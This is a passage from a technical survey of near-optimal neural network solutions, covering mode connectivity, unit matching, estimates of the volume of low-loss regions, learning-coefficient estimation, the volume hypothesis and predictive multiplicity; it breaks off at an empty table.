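A researcher can test whether two networks trained from different random weights belong to the same connected piece of the Rashomon set by choosing a path between them in parameter space and computing the loss at many points along it. If the highest loss is at most L(f_ref) + ε, the whole path lies in the Rashomon set and the two networks are in the same piece. If it is higher, the test is inconclusive, because another path may stay within this limit.

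Researchers call the solutions that training reaches "modes", and they use "mode connectivity" to mean that a low-loss path joins two modes. The loss barrier of a path is its highest loss minus the average loss of its two ends.

### Straight lines and trained curves

The simplest path is the straight line (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the two networks' weights and t runs from 0 to 1. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, compared it with paths whose shape they trained, including the curve

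φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂.

The ends stay where they are, and θ, a third full set of weights, controls how the curve bends. Training minimises the average loss along the curve:

ℓ(θ) = average of L(φ(t)) over t between 0 and 1.

At each step, the program draws a random t, computes the gradient of the loss for the network φ(t) on a batch of examples, and adjusts θ to reduce that loss. A pass over the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

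The table shows the highest training loss and test error on each path. The networks are image classifiers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The loss includes a penalty on large weights.

| Network and data | Loss: ends | Loss: line | Loss: curve | Test error: ends | Test error: line | Test error: curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
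| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

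The straight line between the two VGG-16 networks passes through networks that do no better than random guessing. Along the curve that joins them, the loss never rises above its value at the ends. The two ResNet-164 networks are in the same connected piece of the Rashomon set for any tolerance of about 0.02 or more.

Minimising the average loss along a path can leave a narrow peak. Garipov and colleagues also tried paths made of two straight segments, and on the one for ResNet-158 the average loss was 0.017 but the highest was 0.047. On the two-segment path for the Wide ResNet, the training loss never exceeded 0.037, but the test error reached 10.4%, more than twice the error at the ends. That path would therefore stay inside a Rashomon set defined by training loss but leave one defined by test error, unless the tolerance were about six percentage points.

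Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found similar paths with a method from chemistry that aims to lower the highest loss along the path instead of the average. The method starts with a few networks spaced along the straight line. Gradient descent moves each one downhill, but only at right angles to the path, so none slides along it towards the ends. The method repeatedly respaces the networks and adds new ones where the loss between neighbours is higher than expected. Finding one path takes about as much computation as training the network once.

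Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture. They could connect all ten with nine paths instead of searching for all 45, because joining a path from network A to B with one from B to C gives a path from A to C. The peak loss on the joined path is the higher of the two paths' peaks.

For DenseNet-40-12, a deep network, the average training loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.0008 at the ends of the paths and 0.0046 at their peaks. For a small network with one convolutional layer, it was 0.543 at the ends and 0.638 at the peaks. Whether these paths stay in the Rashomon set depends on whether the tolerance is a fixed amount or a percentage of the lowest loss. With a fixed tolerance of 0.01, the DenseNet paths typically stay in the set and the small network's paths don't. With a tolerance of 20% of the lowest loss, the opposite is typically true, because the DenseNet loss rises almost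 sixfold and the small network's loss rises by only 18%.

### Matching hidden units

The straight line between two networks can have a high barrier even if they compute the same function. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs, and should output ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). In network A, the first hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁) and feeds the first output, while the second computes ReLU(x₂) and feeds the second output. Network B is the same except that the two hidden units have swapped places.

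At the midpoint of the line between A and B, every weight is ½. Both hidden units and both outputs then equal ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2). For the input (2, 0), A and B both output (2, 0), but the averaged network outputs (1, 1). If we relabel B's hidden units before averaging, B becomes identical to A and the barrier disappears.

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that such reordering removes the barrier between almost all the solutions that ordinary training finds, provided the network is wide enough. *REPAIR* (2022) states this conjecture formally. It is hard to test because there are so many possible orders, about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units.

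Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three ways to search for a good order. One matches units by their activity:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record the activation of every hidden unit.
2. In each layer, pair each unit of A with a unit of B so that the total squared difference between their activations is as small as possible. Standard algorithms find the best pairing quickly.
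3. Reorder B's units accordingly, moving their incoming and outgoing weights with them so that B's function doesn't change.
4. Measure the loss on the straight line from A to the reordered B.

Another method compares weights instead of activations. It needs no data and typically takes seconds to minutes, but it improves the match one layer at a time and may miss the best one, which is computationally hard to find in deeper networks. The third method trains the order to lower the loss at the midpoint of the line. It gave the lowest barriers but took far more computation.

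With these methods, Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to find a zero barrier between two independently trained ResNets, on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier but did not remove it, and they suggest that a wider network might reduce it further. Early in training, matching did not remove the barrier even for simple networks. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect by a low-loss straight line. The full Rashomon set, which includes solutions training never finds, is therefore not convex even after reordering. The pair does not refute the conjecture, because training did not produce it.

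*Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) lists depth and complex data as other conditions that make matching harder. It also cites a different matching method that left a low but non-zero barrier between even two-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Being a star domain is a weaker requirement than being convex, because only the straight lines from one central point to every other point must stay inside the set, while lines between other points may leave it.

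Matching pairs of networks is also easier than matching a whole collection. Even if B and C can each be reordered to connect to A, there may still be a barrier between B and C in those orders. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) finds that earlier evidence showed only that networks can be connected in pairs. It also reports that barriers among three networks fell as the networks got wider, the first evidence that one order per network might be enough to connect them all.

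This affects anyone who wants to average many models. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed aligning each network in turn with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the average of unaligned networks may have a high loss. Its method merges networks in pairs instead, so eight become four, then two, then one.

*Git Re-Basin* tested fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets, but not transformers, although its program can also reorder attention layers. Transformers also have symmetries that reordering does not cover. In a standard attention layer, the scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the function unchanged. Two transformers could therefore compute the same function and still have a loss barrier between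 them after the best reordering.

If the barrier is zero after matching, A's function can change gradually into B's while staying near-optimal, because the reordered B computes the same function as B. The original A and B may still be in separate pieces of the Rashomon set in parameter space, since reordering moves B to another point without following a path.

### Wedges that meet in high dimensions

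*Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Fort and Jastrzebski, 2019) proposes a model of why bent paths between good solutions can keep the loss low when straight lines do not. The model treats the low-loss region as many "wedges", each extending a long way in most directions and only a short way in the rest. Because the wedges extend in so many directions, they intersect.

For a three-dimensional example, let the wedges be the three planes on which one coordinate is zero, and let the loss be the distance to the nearest plane, which is the smallest absolute value among the coordinates. The points (5, 3, 0) and (0, 4, 6) are on different planes and have zero loss. Their midpoint, (2.5, 3.5, 3), has a loss of 2.5. But the loss stays at zero on a path that goes straight from the first point to (0, 4, 0), where the two planes meet, and then straight to the second point.

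Fort and Jastrzebski built this connectivity into the model to match earlier findings, so low-loss paths are not new evidence for it. Other predictions are more informative, and they tested several on convolutional networks:

- **The path should turn once.** It should leave the straight line in one direction until it reaches the intersection and in a different direction afterwards. The measured directions were similar within each half of the path and almost perpendicular between the halves.
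- **The middle should be more constrained than the ends.** Each plane in the example has one short direction, but their intersection has two. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the number of short directions was about 300 at the ends of a path and higher in the middle.
- **Many solutions should share one low-loss region.** Fort and Jastrzebski joined up to 11 separately trained networks in this way.
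- **Averaging weights should fail across wedges.** They averaged snapshots from a single training run. With a low learning rate, the average did well. With a high one, the average did worse than a single snapshot, as it should if training had moved between wedges.

To join 11 networks, their program trained new networks at chosen points between them, restricting movement in only ten of the network's many dimensions. With so few restrictions, a low loss would be easy to reach at each point, so the result depends on the loss also staying low between the points. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) later connected many independently trained networks through multi-dimensional regions of low loss, built from triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents.

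### Following a ridge to a simpler network

The "Rashomon ridge" proposal is that, if the best networks form a connected ridge, a researcher could start from a trained network and move along the ridge to one that is easier to interpret. For example, the researcher could look for a network in which some hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero. Deleting that unit would not change the function the network computes, and the researcher could then repeat the search with the smaller network.

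The set of minima of a smooth loss need not be smooth, as the crossing lines ab = 0 show. One argument for the ridge's smoothness uses the theorem that the points where a submersion has a given value form a smooth surface. The theorem doesn't apply to the set of minima, because a submersion whose output is a single number has a non-zero gradient everywhere, and the gradient of a smooth loss is zero at every minimum.

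Cooper's theorem avoids this problem because it uses the error on each training example instead of the total loss, but it applies only to networks that can fit their training data perfectly. It also does not imply that the solutions form a single connected piece, since the curve ab = 1 has two.

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) explains this kind of split in linear networks with invertible weight matrices. The determinant of a weight matrix can't change sign along a path without passing through zero, where the matrix is no longer invertible. Swapping two hidden units reverses the sign, so with at least two units per layer, reordering can always bring two perfect solutions into the same connected piece. The model abx has only one hidden unit, so it can't be reordered this way.

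Networks A and B from the matching example are a counterexample to the ridge proposal in its general form. The target function has kinks only where x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0, so in a perfect two-unit solution, one hidden unit must respond to x₁ alone and the other to x₂ alone. To exchange roles gradually, each unit must at some point respond to a mixture of the inputs or to neither, and the network is then no longer perfect, so no path of perfect solutions, straight or curved, connects A and B.

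The defence is to restrict the claim to overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than the task requires. Here, one extra hidden unit is enough. Suppose it starts with outgoing weights of zero:

1. Set the spare unit to respond to x₂, and gradually transfer the second unit's outgoing weight to it.
2. The second unit is now idle, so set it to respond to x₁, and transfer the first unit's outgoing weight to it.
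3. The first unit is now idle, so set it to respond to x₂, and transfer the spare unit's outgoing weight to it.

The first two units have exchanged roles without changing the function at any point. Draxler and colleagues describe the same procedure for a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Good solutions can be proved connected in some networks with enough extra capacity. The proofs concern sublevel sets. A sublevel set contains all weights whose loss is at most some ceiling, which makes it an anchored Rashomon set in parameter space. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) cites a proof by Nguyen that every sublevel set is connected in sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (2021) states that a general guarantee for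 networks with one hidden layer requires as many hidden units as training examples, which would be 50,000 for CIFAR-10. For deeper networks, the paper leaves open whether layers about as wide as the square root of the number of training examples would be enough.

Critics of the ridge proposal expect any sufficient condition to require a network that is large relative to its task, and they doubt that future AI systems will be large relative to the real world. The results of Draxler and colleagues give this objection some support. Their smallest network fitted CIFAR-100 poorly, with a training loss of 1.62, and the loss along its paths rose by 0.29 on average. Their deeper networks fitted CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the loss along their paths rose by less than 0.02. These rises are upper limits, since lower paths may exist. However, the deeper networks fall far short of the one-unit-per-example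 condition for the theoretical guarantee, so a network can have low-loss paths between its trained solutions without meeting that condition.

Even a connected set of good solutions may not contain a simpler network. In the model abx, deleting the hidden unit means setting b to zero, but no point on the curve ab = 1 has b = 0. Huang and colleagues did find a recurrent network with many removable units, using Hessian Null Space Continuation, but a smaller network may still be too hard for people to understand.

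### Connected networks that use different features

Networks on a low-loss path can make different predictions, so one explanation may not cover a whole connected piece of the Rashomon set. Garipov and colleagues connected two ResNet-164 networks on CIFAR-100 with such a path and averaged the predictions of 50 networks along it. The error was 21.0%, compared with 22.0% when they averaged only the two ends. Averaging identical functions would not have lowered the error, so the path must pass through different ones.

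*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow et al., 2022) tests whether low-loss paths also connect networks that rely on different features of the input. The paper defines a model as invariant to a change in the input, such as a random new background, if the change does not raise the model's loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes from a chosen list. This definition covers which features a network uses but not how it processes them internally.

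One experiment trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images with and without a small added box whose position depended on the correct label. Networks trained with the boxes relied on them and did much worse when the boxes were moved to random positions. Networks trained without the boxes were unaffected by them.

Lubana and colleagues easily found curved low-loss paths between networks that use the object in the picture and networks that use the box, so a continuous path of near-optimal networks can connect the two kinds. Straight paths had a loss barrier, even after the team matched hidden units by activity. When they tested the curved paths on images with randomised boxes or randomised pictures, the loss did not stay low throughout.

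They conclude that if no low-loss straight line connects two networks, even after allowing for symmetries, the networks must rely on different features. This is hard to apply to a particular pair, because a remaining barrier may mean only that the search missed the right order of units. They also warn that fine-tuning (further training on new data) may not stop a network from relying on a misleading feature, since it usually ends at a network that has a low-loss straight line to the original. Fine-tuning failed in this way in some of their experiments. They developed an alternative that searches for a network with a barrier between it and the original, and on synthetic data this reduced reliance on misleading features more than recent methods did.

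Two models can be connected by a straight line of low loss and still use different features. For example, the linear formula with two highly correlated variables has one near-optimal version that ignores x₂ and another that ignores x₁, and every formula on the straight line between them is also near-optimal.

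## Estimating the volume of low-loss regions in neural networks

A low-loss path shows that two networks belong to the same region, but not how much of parameter space the region fills. Researchers measure this as the probability that randomly drawn weights land in the region. For the whole Rashomon set, this probability is the Rashomon ratio. The weights are usually drawn from the same uniform or Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution as a network's starting weights. Researchers use a probability because plain volume would often be infinite. For example, several pixels are never used in the handwritten-digit dataset studied in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025), so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the network's behaviour on this dataset.

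### Why direct sampling fails

The obvious method is to draw many networks at random and count how many are near-optimal. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, did this for small two-class image classifiers, keeping the networks that labelled every training image correctly. Random guessing would label 16 such images correctly once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes and 600 images, the chance is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Random networks don't behave exactly like random guessing, but the number that must be drawn still rises exponentially with the number of images, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images.

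### From distances to a volume

A cheaper method starts at a trained network and measures how far one can move away from it before the loss exceeds the tolerance:

1. Draw a random direction in parameter space.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the loss crosses the cut-off.
3. Repeat this for k directions and average r^p, where p is the number of parameters.
4. Multiply the average by B, the volume of a p-dimensional ball of radius 1.

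The numbers are too small or large for a computer to store directly, so in practice one works with the logarithm:

log V ≈ log B + log((r₁^p + … + r_k^p)/k).

This covers only the part of the region that straight lines from the trained network can reach without leaving the region. It misses parts that only a bent path can reach, as well as any disconnected parts.

The power p causes a worse problem because, in a network with a million parameters, a direction 1% longer than another counts 10⁴³²¹ times as much. The largest term therefore makes up almost all of the average, and the true average usually depends on long directions so rare that no feasible sample includes them.

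Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half with a radius of 1 and half with a radius of 0.01. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean, 0.1. But because of the short axes, the distance from the center to the boundary in a random direction is typically only 0.014. An estimate based on that distance is about 850 orders of magnitude too small. The method is unbiased, because the average over infinitely many directions is correct, but almost every estimate from a feasible number of directions is far too low.

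By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude or more is at most 10⁻ᵐ, so Scherlis and Belrose treat their estimate as a lower bound. This also makes it simple to compare versions of the method, because the one with the largest estimate is almost certainly the most accurate.

They improve the estimate with importance sampling that favours flat directions. They multiply each random unit vector u by a matrix P that stretches flat directions and shrinks steep ones. P has determinant 1, so it doesn't change volumes. They then measure r along v = Pu and average r^p/‖v‖^p. In the ellipsoid above, the ideal P stretches the long axes tenfold and shrinks the short ones tenfold. Every direction then gives r/‖v‖ = 0.1, so a single sample gives the exact volume.

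For a real network, P has to come from an estimate of the curvature. Scherlis and Belrose tried several on a network with 4,810 parameters. The diagonal of the Hessian raised the estimated volume a lot, but the full Hessian hardly helped, which surprised them. They suggest that the flattest directions near the network may not line up exactly with the region's longest directions. For larger networks, they used the record of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps.

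With this method, they estimated that a randomly drawn network would match Pythia 31M, a small language model, with a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. A network counted as a match if the average KL divergence between its output probabilities and Pythia's was at most 0.01. Like the region defined by Huang and colleagues' function-matching loss, the region of matching networks is much narrower than a Rashomon set. The estimate works out to about 39 bits per parameter. Language models usually keep working with weights stored at 16 bits each, so the true probability may be far higher, unless training moved many of Pythia's weights well outside their initial range.

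### Random walks from physics

The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists devised in 2001 to count the states of a material at each energy, can compare volumes that differ by many orders of magnitude. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used it to find how much of parameter space gives each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy:

1. Give every combination the same provisional volume g.
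2. Change a few weights at random and compute the new accuracies. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this exceeds 1, so that the walk favours combinations that seem rare.
3. Multiply g for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.7.
4. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root. Continue until f is almost exactly 1.

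If g were exactly proportional to the true volumes, the walk would visit every combination equally often, so equal visits are a sign that g is close to correct.

The method doesn't rely on straight lines or on one trained network, but the walk can still miss regions that are hard to reach. It is also slow because every step tests the network on all the training and test images. The longest run, for a network with about 152,000 weights, took 645 hours. To save time, Pakman and colleagues examined only a limited range of accuracies, so they could compare volumes within that range but not determine what share of all networks each volume represents.

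### The volume law of singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how the volume of a low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here λ is the learning coefficient, m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. At a regular minimum, where no eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, λ is p/2 and m is 1, which gives the rule for ellipsoids. At a singular minimum, where some eigenvalues are zero, λ can be smaller, so the volume can shrink more slowly.

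Suppose model A predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and model B predicts w₁w₂x. The inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, and the right answer is always 0. The losses are w₁² + w₂² for A and w₁²w₂² for B. Both weights are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.01.

For model A, the low-loss region is a disc of radius 0.1. Its area is 0.031 and the square's is 4, so the region fills 0.8% of the square.

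For model B, the product w₁w₂ must be between −0.1 and 0.1. If w₁ is in that range, which happens with probability 0.1, any w₂ works. Otherwise, the probability that w₂ is small enough is 0.1/|w₁|. Integrating this over |w₁| from 0.1 to 1 adds 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, so the region fills 33% of the square.

The exact shares are πε/4 for model A and √ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) for model B, so A has λ = 1 and m = 1, while B has λ = ½ and m = 2. If the tolerance ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, A's region shrinks by a factor of 100, while B's shrinks by a factor of about six, to 5.6% of the square.

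Because λ describes a limit, it can be inaccurate at a practical tolerance. Near ε = 0.01, B's volume shrinks like ε^0.35, and even near 10⁻⁸ the exponent is only 0.45. λ also doesn't determine the volume by itself, since c can differ between regions. Scherlis and Belrose wanted to compare volumes at a chosen tolerance, so they estimated V(ε) itself.

They also found that the estimated volume around Pythia shrank roughly like ε^(p/2), as it would at a regular minimum. They attribute this to using KL divergence or to the Gaussian distribution, which limits how much flat directions can contribute. The method may also be partly responsible, because nearly every random direction has some steep component. The distance to the region's edge in such a direction is roughly proportional to √ε, and raising that to the power p gives ε^(p/2) even if many other directions are flat.

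### Estimating the learning coefficient

For most networks, nobody can compute λ exactly. Lau and colleagues introduced an estimate for the region around one trained network w* in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies it to transformers. A sampler wanders around w* and visits each setting w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²),

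where n is the number of training examples, β is usually 1/ln n, and γ controls how strongly the sampler stays near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of w*).

We can see why this works by ignoring γ and assuming that the volume with excess loss below u is proportional to u^λ. The density of settings with excess loss u is proportional to u^(λ−1). Weighting this density by exp(−nβu) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ.

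For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h contributes ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ) to the estimate, so γ helps determine which directions count as flat. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 100, a curvature of 1 contributes 0.495, a curvature of 0.01 contributes 0.25 and a curvature of 0.0001 contributes 0.005. The estimate is therefore about half the number of directions with curvature well above γ/(nβ). If the curvatures are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in γ lowers the estimate by about the same amount. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found this log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate for a single trained network. It concludes that estimates for different networks are comparable only if the sampler's settings are the same.

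Two other errors would remain even with a perfect sampler. The first comes from the multiplicity. For model B on the square, with nβ at 10,000 and γ at 0, perfect sampling gives an estimate of about 0.41 instead of 0.5. The second comes from any error in the loss at w*, which is multiplied by nβ. With nβ at 10,000, an error of 0.0001 in that loss would change the estimate by 1. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) studies such problems using the losses u² and u²v² with an unknown constant and random noise added.

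Most researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that takes small gradient steps based on a few examples at a time and adds random noise to each step. SGLD is not guaranteed to be unbiased here. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared it with a slower standard sampler that checks each step and may reject it. The two gave similar estimates for a small ReLU network with between 100 and 100,000 training examples.

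A stricter test needs networks whose λ is known from theory, such as deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row and have no activation functions. Lau and colleagues used these networks but compared each estimate with the lowest λ of any perfect solution, which is only a lower bound on the λ of a particular solution. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) generated solutions whose λ they could calculate exactly, and tested five samplers on networks of up to about 100 million parameters.

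Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where ordinary SGLD was accurate, many of its runs broke down. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adapt the step size to each parameter, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked the networks more reliably by λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because it fails obviously when the step size is too large, so the user knows to reduce it. In a small language model, where the true λ is unknown, ordinary SGLD could give plausible but wrong estimates without any warning.

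Accuracy also depended on how singular the solution was. SGLD's estimates were too low for the most singular solutions and accurate for less singular ones. The two adaptive samplers' estimates were too high for the less singular ones. A difference between two estimates could therefore come partly from the sampler. Other networks may also have kinds of singularity that deep linear networks lack.

When λ is unknown, researchers can check only whether the sampler has stabilized. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) tries 25 combinations of settings, runs four independent sampling chains for each, and rejects combinations whose chains differ too much. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings if the loss spikes or fails to level off, and leaves open how robust this procedure is. Such checks can reveal an unstable sampler, but four chains can also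 produce similar wrong values.

### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, is that training finds weight settings that do well on new data because they fill more of the low-loss region than settings that do poorly. The main alternative is that gradient descent itself favours them. If the volume hypothesis is right, trained networks are fairly typical members of the Rashomon set, at least in their accuracy on new data, but otherwise they may be unusual.

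A blog post by beren gives a simple argument for the hypothesis. If one minimum has half the curvature of another in each of 1,000 directions, the ellipsoid around it has 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁵⁰) times the volume. A few very flat minima should therefore contain most of the volume, and training should usually end in one of them. For this to explain generalisation, flat minima must generalise well. The argument also doesn't account for how many minima of each kind there are, and many small ones could add up to a large volume.

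### Evidence for the hypothesis

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied the Wang–Landau algorithm to a small network that classified points on a spiral. Networks with very high test accuracy filled most of the volume where training loss was very low, especially when the networks were deep. Yang and colleagues extended this approach to networks with up to a million parameters in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025). In the 2026 journal version, they report that the networks that fill the most volume generally do better than those found by conventional training. The advantage is larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that it disappears in one example when the network is wide enough.

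Experiments with "poisoned" networks indirectly support the hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to do well on its training data but badly on a separate set of images. The region of similar networks around it was smaller than the region around a normally trained classifier. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that adding about 3% of wrongly labelled images to the training data noticeably shrank the low-loss region. The support is indirect because these experiments measure the regions around individual networks, whereas the hypothesis is about the total volume of all the good and bad solutions.

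### Evidence against it

Chiang and colleagues found that randomly drawn networks that fit the training data generalise about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein traced this result to the starting weights. Using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, they produced 2,000 networks by training and 2,000 by random drawing. With the original range of starting weights, from −1 to 1, networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and randomly drawn networks averaged 82.8%. With smaller, standard starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while the randomly drawn ones stayed about the same.

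Large weights produce large outputs. Once every training image is on the correct side of the decision boundary, large outputs make the loss and its gradient almost zero, so training stops even if the boundary is very close to some images. Smaller starting weights let training continue and move the boundary further from them. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from random networks that already fitted the data, it improved almost all of them.

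Wider networks did better when SGD trained them but not when Peleg and Hein drew them at random, which suggests that SGD was responsible for the improvement. Extra depth made random networks worse, and trained networks got worse or stayed the same. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, the volume hypothesis fails if the network is wide enough compared with its depth and holds if it is deep enough compared with its width. The effect of depth therefore seems to depend on the problem.

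Peleg and Hein's comparison also depends on how one defines the low-loss region. They accepted any network with no training errors, but SGD went on to reach a much lower normalised loss, which removes the effect of scaling up the weights. A Rashomon set with a tight tolerance on that loss would exclude many of the random networks, and those left might generalise better.

### Sharp solutions that generalise

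Fan and colleagues asked why training on a small data set doesn't find the better networks that training on a large one does. They trained networks on different amounts of data and measured the volume of the low-loss region around each, using only the loss on the small data set. Each estimate used 500 random directions and, for most tasks, a loss ceiling of 0.1.

On MNIST, a network trained on 60 images had a test accuracy of about 67.5%, and one trained on all 60,000 had 97.7%. Both fitted the 60 images, but the low-loss region around the better network was much smaller. So some networks fit the 60 images and also do well on test images, but training on 60 images almost never finds them. As the training set grows, the regions around the poor networks shrink faster, until the region around a better network is the largest. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with CIFAR-10 and two other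 image datasets.

This fits the idea that training favours large regions, but contradicts the claim that the flattest solutions always generalise best. Among networks trained on the same images with different batch sizes, those in larger regions did tend to generalise better. The problem of long directions affects the volume estimates, but on MNIST the shortest and average distances also usually indicated that the better network's region was smaller.

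The results were less clear for two other tasks, spiral classification and arithmetic modulo 97. With enough data, the trained network was sometimes in a smaller region than one trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions may together have a large volume, but they did not measure the total.

The arithmetic task also shows grokking, in which test accuracy rises sharply long after the network has fitted its training data. In the blog post, beren explains grokking as random drift from small regions into much larger ones that generalise. Fan and colleagues found instead that the volume around the network fell steadily throughout.

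### Does the amount of data explain the conflict?

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the evidence against the hypothesis came from very small training sets, while the evidence for it came from larger ones. To test sizes in between, they trained networks on 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes. They used three architectures with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to find which test accuracy has the largest volume among the networks that label every training image correctly. A network drawn at random from that set would most likely have this accuracy.

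The table compares this accuracy with the results of training the smallest architecture on either all the images at every step (full gradient descent) or small batches (SGD).

| Data set | Training images | Random network | Full gradient descent | SGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
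| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

With 30 images, the networks that fit the data vary widely in test accuracy, and training finds unusually accurate ones. With more images, most of the volume lies in a narrower range of accuracies, closer to what training achieves. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

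This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't yet confirm it. The accuracy gap between random and trained networks fell in all 12 comparisons as the number of images increased from 30 to 300, but rose in four of the 12 from 300 to 600. At 600 images, trained networks were still more accurate by 5.4 to 13.5 percentage points. Accuracy gaps also tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%. On MNIST, the random network in the table makes 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, but on Fashion-MNIST that ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Pakman and colleagues also caution that networks with two-valued weights differ from ordinary ones.

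### What volume leaves out

A region's volume doesn't tell us how much the functions inside it differ. In the example with two small models, B's low-loss region is 42 times as large as A's, but all its functions multiply a single input by a number between −0.1 and 0.1. A's smaller region contains functions that use only x₁, only x₂, or any mixture of the two. An explanation that names the more important input could therefore be wrong for some functions in A's region, but not in B's, because B has only one input.

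Networks with equal test accuracy can also differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared two groups of networks that had learned modular arithmetic and generalised perfectly. One group came from sampling the parameter settings that fill the most volume, and the other from ordinary training. After both groups memorised new, noisy data, the first still scored about 95% on the original task, while the second scored about 75%.

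## Drawing a sample of near-optimal models

Testing an explanation across the Rashomon set requires models from that set. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, divide the ways of getting them into enumerating the set, sampling from it, and searching it for models with a desired property. When the set is too large to enumerate, analysts have to sample or search, and the resulting sampled set covers only the part of the Rashomon set that their procedure can reach.

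### Measuring disagreement

Comparing samplers requires a measure of how much their models differ. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Marx, Calmon and Ustun defined two measures relative to a baseline model:

- Ambiguity is the share of cases to which at least one near-optimal model gives a different label from the baseline.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that would change if a single near-optimal model replaced the baseline.

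Suppose four models label five cases, and A is the baseline.

| Case | Right label | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
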